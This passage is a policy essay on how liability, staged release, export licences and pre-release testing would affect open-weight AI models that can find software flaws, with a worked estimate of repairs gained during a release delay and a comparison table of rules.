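Liability rules let developers decide whether to release a model, but can make them pay for harm if they decide carelessly. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that a car is safe, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a drunk driver's victim can sue the bar that served the driver while visibly drunk. Each rule applies to whoever controls that part of the system. On that principle, an open-weight developer should be responsible for its tests and its decision to publish,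 and the person who runs the model for what they do with it.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, including harm from some modified copies of their models. Just Security describes an intense backlash against the bill. A revised EU directive makes companies liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even where liability applies, the victim of a cyberattack would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that the developer had done something wrong.

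### One model under each rule

Suppose a company is about to publish an open-weight model that finds flaws as well as the best closed models did six months earlier. Defenders used those closed models to find 100 flaws on their first day. If repairs take eleven months on average, which is a generous reading of Anthropic's figures, projects have fixed about 42 by now and 58 remain. A further delay of 90 days would allow this many more repairs:

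58 × (1 − e^(−90/335)) ≈ 14

Here 335 is eleven months in days. If a developer in another country publishes an equally good model after 30 days, the delay protects far fewer:

58 × (1 − e^(−30/335)) ≈ 5

Doubling the speed of repair during the 90 days would raise the first figure from 14 to 24.

| Rule | What it requires here | Cost to defenders | If one large country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
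| Tests before release | Attack tests on the original and on retrained copies | A wait of some weeks | Developers there publish untested models, which others can test only afterwards |
| 90-day staged release | Early access for vetted defenders, and weights for everyone later | Small teams outside the scheme wait longest | The head start ends when a comparable model appears there |
| Filtered training data | Removing attack material, retraining and testing again | A model that may be worse at reproducing and repairing flaws | Attackers choose an unfiltered model |
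| Export licence | A government decision before the upload | A refusal also shuts out domestic users, since a public download cannot check nationality | Attackers use that country's models |
| Hosting checks | Cloud companies verify whoever runs the model | Paperwork, and mistaken suspensions during security work | Attackers rent machines there |
| Liability | Evidence of careful testing before release | Fewer free models, as developers avoid the risk | Victims have to sue abroad, with little chance of success |

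When a restriction cuts off one developer's models, substitutes can appear quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter to Anthropic and promoted it as available without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai cannot have built the model in response, but anyone who had lost access to Anthropic's models could download it. A rule that binds only one leading developer may therefore gain very little time.

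The effect of a restriction also depends on which countries adopt it. If the United States required a licence to publish weights, attackers would keep their best free tools, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. If China restricted its open models and the United States did not, attackers would lose more at first, until American developers published equally capable models.

Testing loses the least value when some countries don't take part. An institute can download a foreign model on the day it comes out, run it on widely used code and tell maintainers which unfixed flaws it finds. Testing is therefore justified even with partial participation, and so is delaying a release by up to 90 days if somebody pays for repairs during that time. A unilateral export licence is much harder to justify, because it takes the model away from defenders at home and protects them only until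 a comparable foreign model is released.

A joint rule would need agreement between the United States and China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They could start by agreeing on a common test of hacking ability for models that developers plan to publish. Neither country would have to give up its own models to do this.
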